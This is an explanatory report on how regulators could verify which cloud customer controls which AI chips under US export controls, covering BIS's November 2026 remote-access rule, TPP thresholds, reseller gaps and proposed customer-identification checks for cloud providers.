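# Verifying Which Customer Controls Which Computing Hardware in the Cloud, for AI Export Controls

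## What has to be verified, and who holds the evidence

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods may leave a country and who may receive them. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to accelerators, the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these controls, at first regulated accelerators as it did other goods, by the country a chip went to and the company that took delivery. But a company can also rent a chip's computing power over the internet from a provider, a firm that runs the hardware in a data center. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that the export rules did not cover this service, since the provider ships nothing to the user.

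The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed that. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center, in any country, will give a covered company a large amount of computing power. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a Country Group D:5 country (the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China). Such a rule works only to the extent that someone other than the provider can find out who is using the chips.

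### One claim, six facts

Suppose a regulator wants to check the following claim: company X had 400 H200 GPUs at a site in Malaysia in March. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the accelerators that Nvidia and AMD make; the H200 is one of Nvidia's.) At eight GPUs to a server, that is 50 servers. The claim sounds like a single fact but contains six:

1. Chip identity: the 400 chips are genuine H200s, and each has a serial number of its own.
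2. Location: they stood at that site in Malaysia throughout March.
3. Operator: a named provider ran them.
4. Assignment: the provider gave them to one tenant, meaning one customer account, from a stated time to a stated time.
5. Account holder: a particular legal entity holds that account.
6. Ownership and use: a particular beneficial owner (the person who in the end owns or controls the entity, whatever name is on the account) stands behind it, or a particular downstream user to whom the entity passes the computing power.

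Evidence for one of these does little to establish the next. An inspector who photographs 400 serial numbers in a Malaysian server hall has good evidence of chip identity and location on that day, but none about the tenant. An extract from a company register shows that company X exists and who its directors are, but does not link the company to any chip. A person on site can physically check chip identity and location. Assignment is recorded in the provider's software, while the account holder and the people behind it appear only in contracts, registers and identity documents.

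Research on verification has so far concentrated on the hardware itself. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists two open problems in verifying computing hardware: verifying where a chip is and verifying what workload it runs. It has no separate entry for verifying whose workload it is.

### How much computing power 400 chips hold

US rules measure computing power in total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the definition:

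TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (D = A × B + C) the chip can do, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because datasheets conventionally count each of these as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS may match the speed on the datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of a group of chips.

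For the standard H200, NVIDIA (2023) lists 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion on 8-bit numbers. A footnote adds "with sparsity". Those speeds assume that half of the entries in one of the matrices are zeros in a regular pattern, which the chip can skip; on ordinary data it runs at half the speed. The sum for one chip is therefore:

- 16-bit: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
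- 8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Anyone who overlooks the footnote gets a TPP of 31,664. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000, which is consistent only with the halved figures.

Company X's 400 chips thus come to about 6.3 million aggregate TPP, just over half the 12 million above which the November 2026 rule requires a license. The total depends partly on the chip model. NVIDIA's slower H200 NVL has a TPP of about 13,370 by the same calculation, so 400 of them would come to about 5.3 million. Ownership affects the total far more. If a sister company of X rents another 400 standard H200s under a different name, the two companies together exceed the threshold, at about 12.7 million, though neither account looks unusual on its own.

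### From a dedicated cluster to a model API

Whether anyone "has" a chip in a cloud depends on what the provider is selling.

| What the provider sells | What the customer receives | Is there an answer to "which customer holds which chip"? |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated cluster or whole server | Physical machines that no other tenant uses | Yes, as a list of serial numbers |
| Virtual machine with whole GPUs | A software-defined computer with one or more GPUs attached | Yes at any given moment, but the chips can change from one session to the next |
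| Fraction of a GPU | A slice of a chip, or turns on it | Only as a share: several customers hold the same chip |
| Managed service | A place to submit jobs | Only while a job runs, and only in the provider's logs |
| Model API | Answers from a model | No |

For whole servers, the main complication is repair. The provider replaces machines that fail, so the list of serial numbers for 31 March may differ from the list for 1 March.

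A hypervisor is software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. For AI work, the hypervisor commonly passes whole GPUs through to a tenant. A server with eight GPUs may then host two tenants with four each, which is called co-residency. A tenant who shuts down a virtual machine in the evening and restarts it in the morning may be assigned different chips in a different rack without noticing.

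Providers can also divide a single Nvidia chip among several customers. According to Nvidia's datasheet, one H200 splits into as many as seven instances with 16.5 gigabytes of memory each, so the 400 chips in the example could serve 2,800 customers at once. Providers can let customers take turns on a chip too, a fraction of a second at a time. TPP is defined for a whole chip, so when seven customers share one, somebody has to decide how to divide its TPP among them.

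In a managed service, the customer submits a training job and the provider's scheduling software picks the machines, so the customer may never learn which ones were used. With a model API (an interface through which a customer's program sends text to a model and gets text back), even the scheduling software cannot match particular chips to one customer, because the same chips process requests from many customers in the same batch. An outsider can still ask how much computing the provider did for a given customer, and the evidence for that is usage counts and invoices. The company that runs the model either has its own chips or rents them from another company.

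*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for AI regulation, draws its boundary at about this point. It includes services that give customers enough access to hardware to decide what to run, including some managed platforms, but excludes access to ready-made models. That boundary is sensible for the question of who holds which chip, but it leaves out a good deal of computing, because a covered company can get answers from a model without holding any hardware.

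### The control plane and its records

When the tenant in the example orders 50 servers, the provider's management software, called the control plane, fills the order without a technician moving any equipment. It checks the account's credentials and spending limit, finds 50 free servers in an inventory database, reserves them, sets up a private network between them, loads the tenant's software and starts the billing meter. When the tenant gives the servers back, the control plane stops the meter and returns the servers to the pool. It also writes an allocation record of which account had which machines, with start and end times.

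To establish that a company held the chip with a particular serial number, somebody has to join three records, all of which the provider keeps. The allocation record typically contains an account number and machine identifiers. The asset inventory shows which chips are in which server, and the customer file shows which legal entity opened the account.

So plenty of evidence exists. Heim and colleagues call providers "inherently record keepers", since they need such data to send bills, manage their machines and show that they met their service commitments. But the provider writes nearly all of the records itself. Billing helps keep some of them accurate, because a tenant who pays for 400 GPUs and receives 380 will complain. It doesn't prevent a false name on an account if provider and tenant both want it there. The provider's administrators can also edit the records, and a regulator who receives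 an exported file usually cannot tell from the file whether they did.

Other companies produce some of the records, such as shipping papers, electricity bills and bank transfers. These records are coarse. For example, an electricity bill can show that a hall full of servers ran at full load in March, but not who the tenant was.

Heim and colleagues proposed providers as a check on AI developers, whose reports about themselves may be unreliable. That argument is weaker for export controls, because the provider earns rent from the customer it would have to report. It is weaker still if the provider and user belong to the same group, because there may be no customer account to inspect. Heim and colleagues saw this problem and wanted to cover internal use too, so that a firm could not avoid the scheme by claiming not to be a customer.

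### Up to five companies behind one rack

So far "the provider" has meant everyone on the supply side, but the 50 servers may involve five companies. A property firm owns the building and supplies power and cooling, and it may have no login to any of the machines. A leasing company owns the GPUs, and the provider operates them. A reseller rents them from the provider and sells the computing power to its own customers, one of which is the user who trains a model.

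American regulators and lawyers already treat several of these as distinct. If a data center abroad starts serving covered companies after the chips have arrived, the Bureau of Industry and Security puts the duty to obtain a license on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, addresses companies that own, operate or finance data centers or supply them with hardware. Heim and colleagues define a provider as a legal entity, regardless of physical site. Under that definition, several providers can share a building, and each can occupy more than one.

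Of the five, the reseller makes verification hardest. The provider's records stop at the reseller's account, so even complete, unfalsified records can name the wrong company as the user. The link from the reseller to the user is recorded in the reseller's files, and often in a second control plane that the reseller runs on top of the provider's machines.

### Who could check, and what they normally see

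Governments see documents first, and the January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on shipments of H200-class chips to China and Macau shows how much documentation they can demand. The applicant must list the remote end users who are in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The company that receives the chips must run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns it. A US-headquartered laboratory with no financial interest in any party must also test a sample from each shipment before it leaves. The laboratory's result is strong evidence of what the chips are on the day of the test. The list of end users relies on the applicant's own statements, although BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by whatever methods it finds appropriate.

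The host country's government is closer to the hardware, since it has its own customs data and can send inspectors into the building. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These figures would help verify how many chips there are and, to some extent, where they are, but they would not identify which customers use them.

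The chip supplier knows which serial numbers it made and who bought them first, though the first buyer is often a server manufacturer rather than the cloud provider. After the first sale, the supplier normally hears about a chip only when something breaks. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS now expects exporters to obtain and keep records of a foreign data center's customer checks, including whether persons from the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control those customers. The supplier then has more documents, but the data center wrote them.

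An auditor hired by the provider can walk through the data hall, check serial numbers against the inventory, and sample allocation records and customer files, which a supplier can rarely do. This is the only usual arrangement in which a single outsider may see evidence on all the facts from chip identity to account holder. But the provider pays the auditor and sets the scope of the audit, and the auditor reads allocation records on the provider's screens.

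The last party is the customer. One that rents whole servers can read the identifiers that its GPUs report, time the GPUs on a known task and compare the results with what it ordered. Remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about its identity and the software it runs, can make those readings harder to fake. The customer cannot inspect anyone else's machines, and if it uses a managed service or a model API, it cannot inspect its own either. It does, however, know more than the other four parties about who owns it and what it uses the hardware for. Company X knows whether it trains models for itself or for a parent in Shenzhen, but it has a strong reason to lie if the truth would lose it access to the chips.

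## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

BIS first set out its earlier view, that rented computing falls outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), in a January 2009 advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So even after the chip controls of October 2022, a company in Shenzhen could log in to a server in Singapore that would have required a license to ship to Shenzhen.

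The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the hardware controls to third countries by requiring a license for advanced chips that go there but are "for an entity" headquartered in China or another covered place. That phrase plainly applies when a Chinese company buys servers for its own data center in Malaysia. It is less clear whether it applies when a Malaysian company buys the same servers and rents them to the Chinese one. The 2023 rule did not expressly address that case, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary on the new rule. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand meanwhile became regular top-ten importers of AI chips. The commentary attributes this to data centers built to rent computing power to China, and probably also to smuggling.

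In May 2025, BIS issued a policy statement on cloud providers that train AI models for companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the statement made supplying chips to such a provider a red flag, a warning sign that the exporter has to look into, because the models might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The red flag does not by itself create a license requirement.

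### How a rental can count as a transfer

Section 744.24 of the EAR is the core of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the rule of November 2026. It does not turn the rental itself into an export. The license requirement attaches to the hardware, at the moment when somebody exports it from the United States, reexports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. That person needs a license if all of the following are true:

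1. The item is an advanced chip, a server that contains such chips, or related software or technology.
2. It is destined for a data center abroad.
3. The data center provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, on its own or together with "linked" data centers.
4. The access is to or for covered companies.
5. The person has "knowledge" of this at the time.

BIS reviews license applications case by case, and none of the EAR's usual license exceptions applies. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the license requirement either. The EAR's *de minimis* provisions normally exempt foreign products with a small share of US content, but suppliers who know of the prohibited use cannot rely on them, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

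The rule covers chips that are already abroad because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer" within the country. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that such a change counts as a transfer even if the equipment stays in the same building with the same operator, and that the rule binds whoever possesses the equipment, including an operator who had no part in importing it.

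Suppose a Malaysian provider buys 1,000 H200s in January and rents them all to a local bank. In June the bank gives up 800, and a covered company takes them over. On BIS's reading, the provider has made a transfer that needs a license. An inspector who photographed the serial numbers in May and July would find no difference, because only the allocation records, the contract and the name on the invoice changed.

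Suppliers who ship without a license must also warn the recipient. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the notice must explain that anyone who uses the chips to provide covered companies with more than 12 million aggregate TPP must obtain a license. A dated notice makes it hard for a provider to claim later that it didn't know about the rule, but it isn't evidence of who uses the chips.

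Section 744.24 depends on an export, a reexport or a transfer, so its text does not cover data centers inside the United States. Chips installed in Virginia have not left the country, and under the EAR a transfer takes place within a foreign country. National Law Review notes that the rule therefore does not by its terms apply to computing power rented from a US facility, however much a covered company rents. Coverage depends on where the chips are, whatever the operator's nationality, and WilmerHale finds no exception for foreign data centers that US companies run.

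BIS also added a license requirement for advanced chips shipped to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. The license applications and monthly reports should give BIS a fairly good picture of which companies in the five countries received which chips, but much less information about who rents the chips afterwards.

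### What counts toward 12 million

BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware, so National Law Review did, with approximate figures:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 GPU | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X GPU | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 GPU | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 GPU | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack (72 GPUs) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
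| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack (72 GPUs) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

It takes 758 H200s to reach the threshold, for a total of 12,000,656. With one fewer, the total is about 15,000 short. In whole servers of eight GPUs, it takes 95 servers.

An installation of 95 servers is small by current standards. At roughly 10 kilowatts per server, it draws about one megawatt, whereas BIS's May 2025 guidance directed exporters' attention to data centers above 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. A building's size and electricity bill are therefore of little use for finding a breach. A single hall could hold several covered customers above the threshold among many that the rule does not cover. Checking the figure requires the provider's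 inventory and the allocation records of every covered customer.

The rule counts several facilities as one data center if physical or digital networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them "as a unified whole". The evidence for this is mostly software configuration, which shows whether the control plane can move a job from one site to another and whether the sites share storage. Large cloud providers often manage many sites this way, so a good part of their network may count as one data center. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing that serves covered customers separate from the rest.

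The threshold works less well against a customer that splits its orders among providers. If a covered company rents 700 H200s from each of five unconnected providers, it has 3,500 chips and about 55.4 million aggregate TPP, while each provider supplies only 11.1 million. The customer might connect the five sites closely enough that they become linked, but no provider would learn about the other four rentals from its own records.

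In this example, two unrelated covered companies, X and Y, each rent 400 H200s at the Malaysian site. Each company has 6.33 million aggregate TPP, far below the threshold, and together they have 12.67 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that BIS has not clearly resolved whether a provider must add the two totals together.

The wording used by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) leaves unclear whether computing supplied to different covered companies should be counted separately or added together, so a cautious provider will add it together. BIS's summary of the rule refers to data centers that supply computing to "companies" headquartered in the restricted places, but a few pages later it describes the same control as applying to access for "an entity". Law firms' paraphrases differ in the same way, with WilmerHale using the plural and Katten the singular. The purpose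 of the rule favors separate counting, since BIS wants to stop covered companies from training advanced models, and one company is no closer to doing so because another rents machines in the same data center. The structure of the rule favors adding, because the threshold describes what a data center provides rather than what each customer receives.

The correct reading also determines what an outsider would need to find out. If each customer counts separately, the outsider needs to know which accounts have a common owner. A group that splits an order of 800 GPUs between two subsidiaries is over the threshold only if someone can show that the two belong together. If all covered customers count together, nobody has to prove that link, but the provider needs a complete list of its covered customers. Omitting one customer can reduce the total from 12.67 million to 6.33 million. Under this reading,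 X's position would also depend on Y's order, which X cannot see.

Aggregate TPP adds up whole chips, so it provides no way to count a GPU that a covered customer shares with others or uses only four hours a night.

If the rule is read literally, access to a chip would count in full however brief it is. A covered company that rents 800 H200s for one day would then exceed the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year would not, although the second gets about 320 times as much computing. This is because TPP measures the speed of the hardware, not how long it is used. Averaging over time would treat these cases more sensibly, but a provider would have to choose the period, and a customer who uses 3,000 GPUs for one week in a month would average about 700 over the month. Checking an average would also require the complete allocation log, while checking the literal reading requires only the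 allocation records for the moment when the customer had the most chips.

### Customers who train or provide models for others

The phrase "to or for" covers indirect access too. According to the preamble, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer summarizes it, the control applies if a data center supplies computing to a customer who is not covered but who trains AI models for a covered company, takes part in training them, or merely provides models to one. (BIS writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for artificial intelligence throughout, following an executive order.)

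A laboratory in Singapore might rent 2,000 H200s, use 1,500 of them to train a model for a client in Hangzhou, and keep the rest for itself. The provider's allocation records would accurately show one tenant, a Singaporean company with Singaporean owners. But the fact that triggers the license requirement would be in the laboratory's contract with its client, which the provider has probably never seen. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that obtaining such information may require changes to the data center's contracts with its customers, or to the customers' contracts with their own clients.

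The computing power used to provide a model is even harder to measure. If the laboratory sells access to a finished model through an API, and a company in Hangzhou accounts for 2 percent of the requests, all 2,000 chips may have worked on those requests at some point. Counting all of them gives 31.7 million aggregate TPP, while counting 2 percent gives about 630,000. The correct figure depends on the laboratory's usage logs and on which method of dividing the total BIS will accept, so it can't be determined from a list of serial numbers.

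The rule makes one exception based on type of use. A data center may provide computing to covered companies without a license if the computing is only for a "commercial recommender system" and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Online shops and social media companies use such systems to decide what each visitor sees. The definition that WilmerHale quotes covers only tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. Tools that generate new content do not qualify, and according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), neither do systems that incorporate generative models.

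The "exclusively" condition is difficult to check from outside. The same GPUs can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and a provider that rents out whole servers does not ordinarily look at what its tenants run. The report to BIS relies on what the covered company tells the data center and what the data center tells the exporter. Verifying the report would require the tenant's job logs and code, or a technical method of distinguishing workloads. Identity checks do not help, because the customer may openly be a large Chinese retailer.

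### What an exporter has to know, and to ask

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that a fact is true. Strong signs that a contract with a Chinese tenant exists are therefore enough to give a supplier knowledge of it, even if the supplier has not seen the contract.

To show that it lacked knowledge, a supplier must have the records of the data center's customer checks, including checks on ownership and control, and be able to give them to BIS. National Law Review reports that BIS included ownership because a company could otherwise use a restructuring or spinoff to move its headquarters on paper and continue operating as before.

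Suppliers must thus collect information that goes beyond the condition for requiring a license. For example, a cloud company in Singapore might have an investor from Shanghai who holds 15 percent. Its headquarters and ultimate parent are in Singapore, so it is not a covered company. The checks should still reveal the stake, and the supplier then has to judge whether the investor actually controls the company. Some summaries blur the distinction between what suppliers must check and what requires a license. Jones Day, for example, applies the license requirement to companies that persons from the restricted countries own or control, but the Bureau of Industry and Security limits it to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in those countries.

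If the data center declines to provide the information, or is unable to, that is a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'", unless the supplier resolves it before going ahead. For example, a data center that rents half its GPUs to a reseller with a confidential customer list may not know who the users are. Its chip supplier must still find out, apply for a license or cancel the sale.

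This is probably the most effective part of the rule. Ordinarily a government has to prove that a seller knew something, which gives the seller a reason not to ask. Here, a data center that lacks the information loses its next delivery. But the presumption applies only when information is missing, so it does not catch false information. A data center that hands over a file with a shell company's name, a registration certificate and a director in Singapore has given the supplier what it asked for. The supplier would rather make the sale than find a problem, and it cannot check the file against the allocation records because it has no access to them.

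The duty also depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction, so a new tenant who arrives six months later does not make a lawful sale unlawful. The operator is responsible for that tenant, and may be in a country where BIS has no staff. When BIS has its own information, the rule lets it act more directly by notifying a company that it needs a license for specified items going to certain persons or destinations. After that notice, the license requirement no longer depends on what the company's files contained.

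### The older control and its 50 percent test

BIS maintains that one form of rented access has needed a license all along under the 2023 control on chips "for an entity", section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR. BIS says the control applies when a covered company buys the chips, and also when that company is a data center's "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end user". It adds that companies that broke this requirement should report themselves through a voluntary self-disclosure.

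This test measures a share of the data center, while section 744.24 measures an amount, and the two can give opposite results. With H200s only:

| Chips at the site | Chips that covered companies rent | Above 12 million aggregate TPP? | Above 50 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | X: 400 | No (6.33 million) | Yes (100 percent) |
| 1,000 | X: 400 | No (6.33 million) | No (40 percent) |
| 1,000 | X: 400, Y: 400 | Only if the two are added (12.67 million) | No (40 percent each) |
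| 2,000 | X: 800 | Yes (12.67 million) | No (40 percent) |

To apply the 50 percent test, an outsider needs to know the computing power of the whole data center as well as the customer's part of it. "Total compute" could mean what the operator has installed or what it has rented out. If X rents 400 of 1,000 installed chips and the operator has rented out only 700 in total, X's share is 40 percent of the installed chips but 57 percent of the rented ones. If the total includes all installed chips, a provider could also keep a customer's share below half by adding idle machines.

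Several law firms reject or doubt BIS's account of the earlier rules. Wiley states flatly that US export controls did not bar data centers from providing such remote access before November 2026, citing the 2009 and 2014 opinions. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments "contestable", and National Law Review treats them as a retroactive prohibition. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says more cautiously that the older rules "arguably" did not prevent remote access.

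BIS can answer the argument based on its own opinions. Those opinions address whether a provider exports anything to the user of its service, while the 2023 control covers an earlier event, the shipment of chips to the data center. BIS can consistently hold that renting out a server is not an export but that shipping the server abroad for a Chinese renter requires a license. That is a defensible reading of the words "for an entity".

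It fits poorly with how BIS behaved. In May 2025, BIS described model training for Chinese companies in third-country data centers as a red flag for military uses, which was odd if the largest of these arrangements were already unlawful without a license. The two positions are compatible in principle, because the red flag also applied to customers with less than half of a data center. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* recounts that in January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part of the requirement that covers the most powerful chips from section 744.23 to section 742.6. When BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement still applied. BIS has since confirmed that it did.

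If BIS is right, a provider may need to reconstruct who used more than half of a data center as far back as 17 November 2023, when the 2023 control took effect. It would have to rely on allocation records that it kept for billing and may have deleted.

### Deadlines, and BIS's authority for the rule

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, when it was published in the Federal Register. A later deadline, 17 February 2027, applies only to data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing to covered companies before publication. To continue, they must hold a license by that date, 90 days after the rule took effect. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that a pending application is not enough. The press sometimes confuses the two dates. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules. The public comment period runs into January 2027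 and does not delay any of these dates.

In the provision on existing services, BIS does not define "significant volume", though it probably means the 12 million threshold. WilmerHale observes that BIS also does not identify which prohibition the license would lift. An operator that rented 1,000 H200s to a covered company in 2025 and continues to do so has neither shipped anything nor changed the use of its chips, so it is hard to say which transfer would require the license. Under the provision, an operator without a license may "face future export restrictions", meaning it could lose access to new chips. The threat is serious for a growing provider but mild for one that already has all the hardware it wants.

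It is uncertain whether BIS has the power to make all of these provisions law. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend this authority to remote access, and WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed the change. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it had not become law by 18 November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

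The government also seems to have disagreed internally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency announcing its own rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule at all.

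BIS does not appear to have published guidance on the rule by early December 2026. As the February deadline approaches, providers therefore have to decide for themselves whether to add separate customers together and how to count a chip that several customers share. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS would no longer need a shipment or transfer to require a license, and it could probably also write rules for data centers in the United States.

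## Customer identity checks and the problem of resellers

The last two of the six facts, account holder and ownership, concern the customer rather than the chips. Banks have had to establish both for decades, and a cloud provider would do so in much the same way. Suppose company X, the tenant of the 400 H200s in Malaysia, is registered in Singapore. The provider gets an extract from the Singapore company register, which lists X's directors and shareholders. If the only shareholder is a holding company in Hong Kong, the provider looks up that company too, and continues until it reaches individual people. It then checks their identity documents, compares every name with sanctions and export-control lists, and checks whether the rent comes from a bank account in X's name.

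The provider can get the extract directly from the registry, so X can't easily invent a company. The evidence of who owns X is weaker, because many registries accept the list of shareholders that a company files without checking it, and a nominee may hold shares for someone who appears on no list. None of this evidence identifies a user to whom X resells the computing power.

Egan and Heim noted in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that US cloud providers did not have to verify their customers' identity before giving them access to advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department proposed requiring this in January 2024.

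### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is a proposed rule aimed at foreign hackers, who can rent American servers, do damage and move to new ones before investigators identify them. The rule covers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. This includes virtual machines, whole servers and free trials.

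Each provider would write its own customer identification program. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, contains the minimum information to collect on foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners:

- the full legal or business name, including any other names the business has used
- the address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
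- for a company, the jurisdiction of incorporation and the names of the beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet (IP) addresses from which anyone uses or administers the account, with dates and times

Commerce left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. Customers report most of the remaining information themselves. The payment details and IP addresses are more useful to an investigator because they come from the use of the account and take some effort to disguise.

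Before opening an account, the provider would have to verify the customer's identity, using documents, other methods or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. For customers it could not verify, the program would set out when to refuse the account, when to allow restricted use while checks continued and when to close the account. The provider would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or someone last used it. That minimum is short for export-control purposes. BIS maintains that some rentals since November 2023 needed a license, but a provider could already have deleted its file on a customer who left in early 2024.

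Commerce would see much less than the provider. Once a year, each provider would certify its program and report figures such as the number of accounts whose foreign holders it had not verified. Commerce could inspect the written program and request an audit, but the customer files would stay with the provider unless law enforcement asked for them. An official could confirm that a provider had a sensible procedure, but would rely on the provider's word that it had followed the procedure for a particular account.

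The proposal does not cover foreign subsidiaries of American providers. It also does not cover the Malaysian provider in the example, unless that provider resells an American company's service. The proposal and the November 2026 rule therefore apply to largely different cases. For example, a covered company that rents GPUs in Virginia would have to identify itself under the proposal but needs no license under the rule.

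### Who counts as an owner

Under the proposal, a beneficial owner is an individual who exercises "substantial control" over the customer or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. The percentage is easy to calculate when people hold shares directly. Suppose instead that a woman in Shenzhen owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 40 percent of company X. Multiplying the two gives her 24 percent of X, just below the threshold. But she controls the holding company, so she votes its entire 40 percent. The word "controls" in the definition favors using the 40 percent figure, but the definition contains no method for chains of companies.

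Customers can also stay below the ownership threshold by dividing the shares. If five partners hold 20 percent each, none of them reaches it. The provider then has to decide whether any of them has substantial control, and Commerce asked for public comment on how to define that term.

For export controls, a bigger difficulty is that only individuals can be beneficial owners. Say that company X, in Singapore, is a wholly owned subsidiary of a listed company in Shenzhen whose largest individual shareholder has 10 percent, so nobody reaches the 25 percent threshold. The provider might name X's director, who lives in Singapore, as the person with substantial control. Its file would then contain a Singaporean company, address and director. The minimum list has no entry for a parent company, yet X is a covered company under the November 2026 rule because of where its parent is headquartered. To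 use the 2024 checks for export controls, a provider would also need to ask who the ultimate parent is and request the group's accounts or ownership chart.

A customer would be exempt from verification if it and all its beneficial owners are US persons, a category that includes anyone located in the United States. A Delaware subsidiary of the same Shenzhen company, with a manager in California, could argue that it qualifies. The argument fails if the provider concludes that an executive in Shenzhen has substantial control over the subsidiary, but the provider can conclude this only if it knows that the parent exists.

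### Reports on large training runs, and the status of the proposal

Providers would also have to tell Commerce when they knew that a deal with a foreign person could result in the training of a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks. The report would be due within 15 days and would identify the customer and its ultimate owner, estimate the number of operations in the training run, and give the planned dates and the type of accelerator. It would not include the chips' serial numbers or location, so Commerce would learn roughly how much computing a company planned to use but not which particular chips it would run on. Commerce did not define "large" numerically in the proposed text and planned to publish the technical conditions separately.

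In one of the text's examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in a third company's building. The American company, not the building's owner, has to report. This is sensible because the company doing the training knows who the client is. The requirement would also cover an American laboratory that, like the Singaporean one, trains a model for a client in Hangzhou.

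The proposal rests on two executive orders. The first, which Trump signed in January 2021, calls for the identity checks. President Biden's order of October 2023 added the reports on training runs and the explicit duties for foreign resellers. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the parts of the proposal that matter most for AI have lost much of their legal basis. According to AGORA, the rule was still a proposal in March 2025. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a page on an unofficial tracking site, showed no final version in February 2026. Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule since, so no provider has had to run these checks.

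### Checks for large customers, and checks inside China

Egan and Heim propose that providers check only customers who use more than a set amount of computing, measured in total operations. A provider can calculate this from the chip-hours it bills, so 700 chips rented for a year count for far more than 800 rented for a day. Providers would verify the large customers, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile from the government. Companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, could not rent above the threshold.

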